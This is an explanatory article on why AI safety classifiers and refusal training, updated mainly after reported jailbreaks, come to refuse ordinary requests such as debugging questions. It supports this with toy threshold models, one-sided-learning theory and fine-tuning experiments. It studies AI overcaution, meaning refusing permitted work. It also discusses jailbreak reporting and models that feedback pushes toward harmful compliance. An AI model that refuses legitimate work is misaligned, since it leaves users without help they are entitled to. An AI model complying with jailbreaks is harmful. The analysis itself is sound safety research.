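# Why defenses that learn only from attacks come to refuse harmless requests

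## How AI defenses are updated, and the two errors they make

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can give help that their developers do not want them to give, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or code for breaking into a company's network. Developers therefore add defenses, meaning anything that stops a model from helping with a harmful request. A defense may be a tendency to refuse that is trained into the model itself, a set of written rules, or a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that scores requests or answers for risk and blocks those that score too high. Some people look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its defenses. When developers learn of a jailbreak, they normally change the defense to stop it.

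One such change took place in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompting technique that got Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to identify weaknesses in software despite the model's defenses. About two weeks later, Anthropic had a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer with no connection to the attack who pastes in a crashing function and asks what is wrong with it may now be blocked where the earlier classifier would have allowed the request. An older, less capable model then answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

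### Three places to change a defense

The model's own training is the slowest defense to update. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one form of this training, in which a model learns the company's safety policies and then reasons about them when a request comes in. To change what the model learned, the developer has to retrain it and check that everything else still works. Trained refusals are also fairly weak on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested jailbreaks about chemical weapons and found that 86% succeeded against a model with only its trained refusals, compared with fewer than 5% when classifiers guarded the same model.

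A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it guards, so the classifier is the natural part to update in an emergency. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), producing a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it takes one to two hours, and deploying it sometimes takes days. The developer has a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then adds them to the training data. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may require a new kind of defense, for which Anthropic allows weeks to months. A quicker option than retraining is to change a single number, lowering the classifier's threshold, which is the risk score above which it blocks.

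How quickly a change to a written rule takes effect depends on the system that reads it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a policy every time they classify something, so a new sentence in the policy takes effect at the next request. OpenAI uses an internal tool of the same design and can update its policies in less time than it would need to retrain a classifier. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate, and in some launches this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

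Editing Anthropic's rules, by contrast, doesn't affect the classifier until the company retrains it. The rules, called a "constitution", list permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model turns them into training examples for the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a full update that took several weeks, in which the company rewrote the rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

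### What sets an update off

Developers update their defenses mostly in response to successful attacks. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across most questions in a field. Anthropic also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and it runs stronger classifiers after the fact to find jailbreaks that the live ones missed. Governments report flaws too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, others to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates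 a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI closed them within one business day.

These routes bring in only evidence that a defense let too much through. Companies also hear about the opposite error from users who complain, and the biology revision just mentioned loosened a classifier because it was blocking too much. But jailbreak bounties don't pay users for reporting that a harmless question was refused, and those users may just rephrase the question or take it elsewhere.

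### Misses, false refusals and the threshold between them

A miss, or false negative, occurs when a defense lets a harmful request through. A false refusal, or false positive, occurs when it refuses a harmless request, blocks it, or hands it to a weaker model. The attack success rate measures misses as the share of attack attempts in a test that obtain a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defense refuses.

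Both rates depend heavily on the test. The 86% above came from one collection of jailbreaks. On another, drawn from human testers' attempts, Sharma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 14% for a model with trained refusals only, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the harmful questions to get past a classifier. False refusal rates also vary with the requests tested, so a rate means little unless those requests are specified. The team's later classifiers, built to block chemical-weapons content, increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

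A filter's measured error rates also depend on what counts as a block. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter against malicious instructions planted in the material that an AI system receives from connected tools. The filter can deny a case or refer it to a human reviewer. If referrals count as blocks, the filter catches 94.77% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 11.70%. If only denials count, it catches 0.80% of attacks in the same run, with a false positive rate of 1.51%. Readers can't tell from either pair of rates that the filter referred 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which would rule it out for most services.

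The same caution applies to company figures. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks. It is an upper limit on the disruption to users, and it counts sessions rather than requests, so it can't be used to work out a false refusal rate.

Lowering the threshold for blocking requests can catch more attacks, but it can also block more harmless requests. Suppose a classifier gives an open attack a risk score of 0.9, a disguised attack 0.5, a programmer's question about a memory error 0.6 and a request for a cake recipe 0.02. With the threshold at 0.7, the classifier blocks the open attack but allows the disguised one and the programmer's question. At 0.45, it blocks both attacks and the programmer's question. No threshold can block the disguised attack and allow the programmer's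 question, because the question has the higher score.

Only a classifier that scores the two differently can do that. Retraining may produce one, but it may also raise the score of everything that resembles the newest attack. The programmer's question then crosses the threshold even though the threshold hasn't changed.

In practice, developers often set a limit on one error and minimize the other. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. These limits included an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

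An earlier prototype, built without such limits and mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Improved classifiers for the same forbidden content refused about 1.74% and also let through fewer of the testers' attacks, though the testers had not designed those attacks against the improved version. Reducing one error necessarily increases the other only if the classifier stays the same.

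### Why most blocks can be wrong

A false refusal rate of half a percent sounds harmless. Whether it is depends on how rare harmful requests are. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. (The numbers are invented, but round figures make the effect easy to follow.)

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
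|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The filter makes about 5,095 blocks, of which only 95, or about 2%, are correct. In a laboratory test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, the same filter would make 950 correct blocks and 5 wrong ones, so more than 99% of its blocks would be correct. The filter's error rates are the same in both settings, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of requests.

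Improving the catch rate barely raises the share of blocks that are correct above 2%. If an update raises the catch rate from 95% to 99%, the filter stops only four more attacks. If the same update also raises the false refusal rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the filter blocks another 1,000 harmless requests, or 250 for each additional attack stopped. That may or may not be worthwhile, depending on what the four attacks would have done. Cutting false refusals raises the share of correct blocks much more. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter wrongly blocks about 500 requests, and 16% of all blocks are correct.

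One approach is to filter twice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first screens all traffic with a calculation on the model's internal activity, which takes little computing. It sends the exchanges that look suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier before refusing any of them, so a false alarm at the first stage uses only some extra computing time. If nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in the example were among that 5.5%, about one in 550 requests at the second stage would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 at the first.

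In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. The second check explains only part of that drop, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused 0.073% of real traffic.

### Drift and deliberate strictness

A single update can lower one error rate and raise the other, as Anthropic found in a test for the 2025 safeguards report. The company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier jailbreak testing, split them by date, and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. Attack success on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the rise to heavier blocking of general biology and expected that more examples of harmless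 advanced biology would probably bring the rate back down.

The update made attacks about twenty times less successful and added 3.6 points of false refusals on a deliberately hard set, which looks like a good tradeoff on its own. But attackers find another jailbreak, and another update follows. Measuring one update doesn't show whether the next will add a similar number of false refusals, add none, or reverse some of the increase. We therefore need to know what happens to harmless requests over many updates if only misses trigger them. Part of the difficulty is that a developer can discover that an allowed request was harmful, but rarely learns that a blocked one was harmless.

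A high false refusal rate does not prove that such a drift has occurred, because the developer may have intended the high rate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding as uses the classifiers are not meant to block, and accepts that any blocks there are probably false positives caused by the margin.

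In biology, Anthropic went further and launched the model with almost all queries blocked. It says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. OpenAI also often begins a launch with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In each of these cases, someone chose the strictness, expected it to block harmless requests, and could later reverse the choice.

The false refusal rate may drift to a level that nobody would have chosen at the start, even if somebody approved every update for a good reason. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026), about another of Fable 5's safeguards, that users "may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers" against new threats.

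The programmer with the crashing function cannot tell whether the refusal comes from deliberate strictness or from drift, since it looks the same either way. The developer can tell by running a fixed set of harmless requests through the defense before and after every update and comparing the refusal rate with the intended one. Deliberate strictness shows up as a jump in refusals on the date of a decision, while drift shows up as a gradual rise that no decision explains. A wide safety margin makes drift harder to notice, because the developer already expects some harmless requests to be refused and can mistake the additional refusals for those.

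## Why updating only on successful attacks increases false refusals

A toy model shows how false refusals build up when a developer updates a defense only after successful attacks. In the model, the defense is a single classifier, and the developer can change only its threshold.

### A classifier with one adjustable number

Suppose the classifier gives each request a risk score s between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score t or higher. Harmless requests mostly score low and harmful ones mostly score high, but the two groups overlap. Suppose the scores have density 2(1 − s) for harmless requests and 2s for harmful ones. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that score t or higher, which is (1 − t)². The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that score below t, which is t².

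The most important assumption here, and a realistic one, is that some harmless requests resemble attacks. Without that overlap, a developer could lower the threshold without refusing more harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, a routine programming question that contains a violent verb. When developers train a model to reject more toxic prompts, it often rejects more harmless prompts like this one too.

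Now let an attacker get a harmful request past the classifier. The developer hears of it and lowers t to that request's score, the smallest change that would have blocked it. A successful attack must have scored somewhere between 0 and t, and the average score of harmful requests in that range is 2t/3. Each update therefore cuts the threshold by a third on average. Starting from 0.9, the average path looks like this:

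| Updates so far | Threshold | False refusals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 16% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 54% | 7% |

Measured only on attacks, all three updates look like successes. The table uses the average threshold, and individual runs would vary around it. The average false refusal rate across many runs is slightly higher, at 20.5%, 40% and 57% after one, two and three updates.

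Updates can make the defense stricter, but nothing makes it looser. Updates become less frequent as the threshold falls, because most attacks succeed at a threshold of 0.9 but only about one in 14 succeeds at 0.27. The threshold still keeps falling, because it always equals the lowest score of any reported attack. One unusual attack can therefore set the strictness for every user. After 100 randomly chosen attacks, the threshold averages about 0.09, and the classifier refuses roughly 83% of harmless requests. Attackers who look for low-scoring wordings would lower it faster. If no harmful request could score below 0.3, the threshold would stop falling at 0.3, and the classifier would refuse 49% of harmless requests.

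How fast the threshold falls also depends on which attacks people report. *Learning from partial correction* (2017) analyzes a learner with nearly the same rule, which starts with a threshold of 1 and lowers it to the lowest point on which an expert has corrected it. If the expert always corrects the most glaring error, the threshold falls one point at a time, and halving the error on a list of c points takes c/2 rounds. If the expert corrects points at random, a few rounds are enough, however long the list. Similarly, a crude attack that scored just below the threshold lowers it very little, while a well-disguised one with a very low score lowers it a lot.

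### What happens when some refused users complain

So far the developer hears only about misses. Suppose some users report false refusals as well, and the developer moves the threshold by the same small step after every report, down for a miss and up for a false refusal. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, a the probability that someone reports a miss, and r the probability that someone reports a false refusal. Reports of misses then arrive at a rate of p·a·t² per request, and reports of false refusals at a rate of (1 − p)·r·(1 − t)². A high threshold produces more of the former and a low threshold more of the latter, so the threshold settles where the two rates are equal:

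t/(1 − t) = √((1 − p)r / (pa))

Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a service is harmful, and people report half of all misses and one in 2,000 false refusals (r = 0.0005). The threshold then settles at about 0.5, and the classifier refuses 25% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it misses 250 harmful ones and refuses about 250,000 harmless ones, and each kind of error leads to about 125 reports. The developer receives equal numbers of both complaints and could easily conclude that the defense is well balanced.

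If people report one false refusal in 20 (r = 0.05), the threshold settles at about 0.91 and false refusals fall to 0.8%. This crude classifier then misses 83% of attacks, which may be much worse. Where the threshold settles depends only on the reporting rates and the share of harmful requests, not on how much harm each kind of error does.

A strict ratchet therefore requires r to be exactly zero. With even a few complaints, the threshold stops falling, but if complaints are rare, it stops at a point nobody chose. That point can move even when nothing about the harmless users has changed. If attacks become ten times as common in the example with r = 0.05, false refusals rise from 0.8% to 5.8%. A new bounty for jailbreaks also increases false refusals, because it raises a. False refusals also increase if a developer adds hundreds of variations of each reported jailbreak to the training data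 but only one corrected example for each complaint, because the steps toward strictness are then larger than the steps back.

### Why so few refused users report it

None of these sources measures r directly, but how often people use rating buttons gives a rough idea of its size. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of turns. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of the publicly deployed chatbot BlenderBot 3 gave a thumbs down to 2.2% of its messages, mostly because they were nonsensical or off topic. If users reported 0.6% of false refusals, the classifier in the toy model would settle at refusing 5% of harmless requests.

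Refused users don't seem to complain more often than others, even though refusals are annoying. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked this in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where visitors compare chatbots. From each collection, they took 1,000 random turns, 1,000 that drew negative feedback and 1,000 that drew positive feedback. Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' responses in every group, with little difference between groups, and people mostly criticized bad answers. This evidence is indirect because the count mixes justified refusals with false ones, but they defined negative feedback broadly enough to include simply rephrasing the request.

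Many users who are refused will probably rephrase their request, which can make them look like attackers. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose, is refused, and asks again in more clinical language leaves the same pattern in the logs as an attacker trying different disguises. If the nurse's new wording works, a developer looking for jailbreaks may count it as one.

Other users change the subject. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates users with harmless intentions who do this. After a refusal about persuasion techniques, one might ask about communication strategies. The instructions forbid these simulated users from repeating the refused question or explaining its innocent purpose. The designers assumed this behavior rather than observing it in real people. But if real users do behave this way, the log contains only a refusal and a question that looks unrelated.

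Some users never learn that a defense intervened. A person who doesn't notice that a weaker fallback model answered may just think the answer is poor. When a program sends the requests, the refusal may end up in an error log that nobody reads. Spam filters have had this problem for decades, because many people never open the spam folder and so never find the legitimate mail in it.

Blame also pushes companies toward stricter defenses. When an attack gets through, there is an example of it, a person who reported it and possibly a news story, and someone may have to explain why the defense allowed it. False refusals are spread across many people, who each lose a few minutes or give up on a task. Employees can be held responsible for the next attack if they loosen a defense, but if they tighten it, they will probably never hear from the people it turned away.

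### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this learning from one-sided feedback, because the learner finds out the truth after one decision, such as allowing a request, but not after the other, such as blocking it. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the standard version, in which a learner either tastes or discards each apple it is shown. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner discovers only the first kind. Tasting corresponds to allowing a request, and discarding a good apple corresponds to a false refusal.

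The effect of missing feedback depends on what the learner has to find. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) compare two tasks that are equally easy for a learner who is always told the right answer. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds that kind and then avoid it, making only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, a learner who tastes everything keeps biting into rotten apples, and one who discards everything never finds the good kind, so mistakes grow with the number of apples. A defense that starts out permissive and looks for a few forbidden topics faces a problem like the first task, while one that blocks nearly everything in a field and then has to find out which questions were harmless faces a problem like the second.

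Helmbold and colleagues also found a general remedy, in which the learner accepts some of the requests it would otherwise refuse. It picks these requests at random, and less often over time. Suppose a learner with full feedback would make at most M misses and F false refusals. With one-sided feedback, the randomized version makes on average at most M + 2√(TF) mistakes over T requests. If M and F are both 10 and T is a million, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to about 6,300, which is still only 0.6% of requests. That percentage falls as T grows.

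Raman and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible result for many tasks. When one of the rules the learner considers is exactly right, the worst-case number of mistakes under one-sided feedback can stay constant, grow with the square root of T, or grow in proportion to T. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow in proportion to T. Anything learnable with full feedback is still learnable with one-sided feedback, but often with mistakes that grow with √T instead of staying constant. If the labels contain errors, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule also grows roughly with √T.

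*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that a learner can manage the same tasks without randomness, with a guarantee weaker by a factor of about √(log T), where T is the number of cases. Choosing the order of the cases can help more. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that receives a whole batch and decides which apple to look at next, as a company decides which applicants to interview first. The number of mistakes then grows logarithmically with T or slower for some tasks, but still grows roughly as √T for others.

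One-sided feedback alone therefore does not make a learner ever stricter. The learner becomes stricter over time when it never tests its refusals by allowing some requests it would otherwise refuse. But such tests are less practical for an AI company than the theory suggests. The theory treats wrongly refusing a request and wrongly allowing one as equally bad, and it assumes that allowing a request always reveals whether it was harmful. No developer would answer a suspected request for a nerve agent recipe to find out what the user does with it, and the developer might never hear of any misuse.

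A developer can avoid that risk by having someone read the blocked request instead of answering it. The same mathematics covers this case. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021), the learner finds out the truth by investigating, for example by checking a credit card payment that might be fraudulent. Investigating everything is too expensive, so the learner randomly draws one plausible set of beliefs from those that fit the evidence so far and acts as if it were true. It therefore investigates more often when the plausible beliefs disagree about a case, and its extra losses again grow roughly with √T.

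### Loans, bail and the hot stove

Banks have the same problem with loans, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Courts have it with bail, because a judge learns whether a defendant returns for trial only after releasing that defendant. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that it makes predictions hard to evaluate as well as hard to learn, since the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that such a learner may not even be able to observe its own losses. An AI developer who carefully studies the requests a classifier allowed can therefore get a good estimate of its misses, but cannot estimate its false refusals from them.

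Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that retraining on such data can leave a wrongful rejection in place forever. In lending terms, their proof describes a bank where a tenth of applicants belong to a group whose repayments are unrelated to anyone else's. The group only narrowly deserves loans. Because the first few repayments are noisy, the bank's estimate for the group has a fixed chance of falling just below the cutoff. The bank then rejects the whole group, sees no more of its repayments and has no reason to revise the estimate. The total loss then grows in proportion to time, however often the bank retrains.

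A classifier can also stop getting new data about harmless requests that share wording or form with attacks. For example, if it blocks nearly all questions about memory errors, it can't learn whether they are safe from the millions of cooking questions it allows.

To fix this, Jiang and colleagues add an allowance for uncertainty to the bank's estimate and approve any applicant whose total clears the cutoff. The bank then lends to people it knows little about and learns from the result. AI companies do the reverse with their safety margins, blocking requests because they are uncertain about them. That may be the right choice where a single miss could be catastrophic, but it also keeps the companies from gathering the evidence that would justify narrowing the margin later.

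This kind of drift can happen without attackers. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes it in people and organizations as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. People return to whatever worked and avoid whatever disappointed them. They find out that they overrated something when they try it again, but if they underrated it, they keep the mistaken belief because they stay away.

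Even partial avoidance is enough to bias a learner's estimate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries something twice whose true average payoff is zero. If the two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. An initial average of +1 then shrinks to an expected 1/6, because ten new observations dilute it, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14 instead of zero, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. Each learner averages its observations correctly, so the bias comes entirely from making fewer new observations after a bad start than after a good one.

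The bias eventually disappears if the learner keeps making observations, and it reverses if the learner more closely examines whatever seemed bad at first. By this reasoning, a developer who examines distrusted kinds of requests more closely than trusted ones would tend to be too lenient. Denrell and March found that adapting more slowly and less precisely also reduces the bias, but people then stay longer with alternatives that really are bad. The equivalent for a defense is to wait before responding to each attack, which leaves real vulnerabilities unfixed.

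### Where the drift does not occur

Most spam filters run at a very low false positive rate, even though users rarely check what was blocked and so might not notice a drift toward blocking more good mail. Users mind losing good mail much more than receiving junk (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006), so developers held false positives down and looked for other ways to catch spam. By changing how they trained the filters, Yih and colleagues cut missed spam by up to 20% with one learning method and 40% with another, at the same low false positive rate. Spam filter developers have a commercial reason to avoid false positives because the people who lose good mail are their customers. With an AI defense against weapons or hacking, most of the people a missed attack would hurt are not customers, so commercial interest doesn't favor low false refusal rates as clearly.

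The spam results also point to the largest gap in the toy model, which is that real developers can do more than move a threshold. Suppose retraining separates the two groups better, so that false refusals are (1 − t)⁴ and misses are t⁴. At a threshold of 0.5, both error rates drop from 25% to about 6%. Anthropic achieved something similar when it replaced its overcautious early prototype. But if the developer then goes back to lowering the threshold after each attack, false refusals rise again, though more slowly. On the average path from 0.9, they reach 8% after three updates instead of 54%. A single improvement delays the rise in false refusals, but only further improvements can prevent it. Whether retraining on attacks brings such improvements has to be tested experimentally.

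Some learning methods work well with one-sided feedback without modification. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that such feedback can badly impair learners that change only after a mistake, such as the perceptron, an early and simple kind of classifier. This makes sense, because the feedback reveals only one kind of mistake, letting a bad item through, so every change makes the learner stricter. Unmodified margin-based learners did well, and better than learners that used the apple-tasting remedy, which collected more labels than they needed. A margin-based learner also changes when it was right by a narrow margin, so harmless items that only just got through can move its boundary outward. An AI developer could use the many such requests in its logs in the same way, although they contain no information about requests far beyond the boundary.

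Reviewing a random sample of blocked requests works more directly because it finds false refusals that users don't report. If reviewers check one in 20 blocked requests and recognize the harmless ones, r is at least 0.05 even if no user complains.

Commercial pressure can also reveal false refusals. Users who are refused too often may move to a competitor, and a business customer whose software stops working will complain. This probably works best for common and profitable uses such as programming. If a few hundred toxicologists cancel their subscriptions, revenue barely changes, and even a noticeable drop wouldn't show which refusals caused it. Their departure may even make the defense look better, because the refusal rate in the remaining traffic goes down.

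### When users' ratings push a model toward compliance

If we reverse the reports in the toy model, so that refused users complain but nobody reports missed attacks, the threshold rises until the classifier blocks nothing. Developers can come close to this if they tune a model on user ratings alone, because someone who asked for harmful help and got it has no reason to complain. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When they read those prompts, they saw that users tend to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. Some of the praise in LMSYS came from people who were trying to jailbreak the model and wanted to encourage it.

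Ratings are also a poor way to tell false refusals from correct ones. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals on every measure. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the response, while the user's intent accounted for about 0.04%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with those refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction stayed slightly below that of people who saw no refusals. A developer who followed these ratings would reduce justified refusals along with false ones.

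In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this effect can be. They trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers and can then guide its training, on about 186,000 examples of user reactions from WildChat. In 572 of these, the user had reacted badly to a correct refusal, so the team fixed the label. They also trained a version without the fixes and tested how often each model picked the better of two responses. On sensitive prompts, where refusing was right, accuracy was 90.4% with the fixes and 28.5% without them, well below the 50% that guessing would give. On normal prompts, where answering was right, it was 72% with the fixes and 97% without.

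The corrected labels made up about 0.3% of the data, but they changed both error rates substantially, in opposite directions. A small amount of biased feedback is therefore enough to shift the boundary between answering and refusing. Correcting the bias also has a drawback, because the corrected model preferred the wrong response on 28% of normal prompts.

A company may well use attack reports to update its classifiers and user ratings to update the model behind them. The classifiers would then block more and more harmless requests that look like attacks, while the model would become more willing to answer harmful requests that the classifiers miss, so the two effects would not cancel out.

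## Experiments on what attack-only training does to harmless requests

When developers train a model on attacks, it may learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, or it may just refuse more of both. Researchers have tested this mostly on small open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The training nearly always makes the attacks less successful, but how often the model then refuses harmless requests depends largely on what else the training data contains.

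### Early measurements of the tradeoff

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of human judgments at Anthropic. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two responses. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The team then trained preference models, which predict the response people would prefer, on different mixtures of the two sets. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share from each set varied in steps of ten percentage points.

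A preference model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. The one trained only on harmlessness had learned to prefer unhelpful responses. Models trained on both sets did well on both. Giving harmlessness ten times its normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

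The same problem appeared in the assistants the team trained with these preference models. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data collection. Crowdworkers always marked the more harmful response, so the assistant learned what not to do but not what a good answer to a difficult request looks like. Saying "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good harmlessness score, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A jailbreak report has the same gap as their harmlessness data. It contains an answer the model should not have given, but nothing about the harmless requests that resemble the attack.

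Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three small open models on the mixtures. Most of the safety examples paired a malicious instruction with a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models substantially less harmful. With 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to kill weeds.

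Safety examples made up only 9% of that largest mixture. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because the model still answered general instructions and its scores on three standard benchmarks of reading, knowledge and common sense changed by less than one percentage point. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless examples like those in XSTest.

Bai and colleagues used different prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a preference model could do well by recognizing which set a prompt came from. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated the two goals more carefully by having annotators rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The goals still conflict, but not for every kind of helpfulness. According to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), models trained on helpfulness do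 best on standard tests of helpfulness, while models trained on harmlessness do better on tests that penalize answers that only look helpful.

### Training on attacks and nothing else

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of attack data. They started with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, that already refused most harmful requests. They had each model answer 5,000 jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection 64 times each, and used three classifiers to label each answer harmful or safe by vote. They kept the prompts that drew harmful answers on some attempts but not others, which left 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one. They used one of the model's own safe responses as the correct answer to each prompt.

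They built five training sets from this pool. One contained the half of the attacks that had succeeded most often, and another contained a random half. A control set contained the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, to show what retraining does by itself. The last two sets contained the same attacks as the first two, but alternated each attack with a harmless request that resembled one, such as a long role-play scenario with an innocent purpose.

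The results for the larger model were as follows. The ranges in the third column come from two different test sets.

| Training data | Attacks that succeed | Attack-like harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
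| Hardest attacks, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

After training on fewer than 1,200 attacks, the larger model refused about four in five harmless requests that looked like attacks and about a third of those that did not. The smaller model changed more. Its attack success rate fell from 20.1% to about 1%, while its refusals rose from 14–22% to 90–94% on attack-like requests and from 5.1% to 44–55% on plain ones. Retraining alone explains little of this. In the larger model, training on the control set raised refusals of attack-like requests by 8 to 10 points, compared with about 60 points for training on the hardest attacks, and hardly changed refusals of plain requests.

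In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful requests among a million, training on the hardest attacks would lead the service to stop about nine more of the 100 and refuse about 275,000 more of the harmless requests. These figures assume that real traffic resembles the plain test prompts, which come from a safety dataset and are probably more sensitive than what most people ask. Even if the true increase in wrongful refusals were a hundred times smaller, the service would refuse about 290 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stopped.

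Adding attack-like harmless requests to the training data prevented many of the refusals caused by attack-only training. Compared with training on the same attacks alone, refusals of attack-like harmless requests fell by 22 to 49 points across the two models, and refusals of plain harmless requests fell by more than half. However, attack success on WildJailbreak rose by 2 to 6 points. In the example service, the larger model trained on the hardest attacks and these harmless requests would stop about six more attacks than the original model and refuse about 98,000 more harmless requests.

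The mixed models still refused two to four times as many plain harmless requests as the original models. The larger model also lost most of its safety improvement on WildGuardMix, a second collection of attacks. The original let 3.2% of those attacks through, and the mixed versions let through 2.9% and 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues call mixing a strictly better tradeoff than training on attacks alone, but every mixed model let more WildJailbreak attacks through than its attack-only counterpart.

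With mixing, training on the hardest attacks gave better protection than training on random ones, but training on random attacks reduced refusals of attack-like harmless requests by 11 to 19 points compared with the hardest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader selection, including attacks that rarely work, teaches the model a finer distinction. Developers who respond to successful jailbreaks tend to collect the hard kind, because people seldom report attacks that fail.

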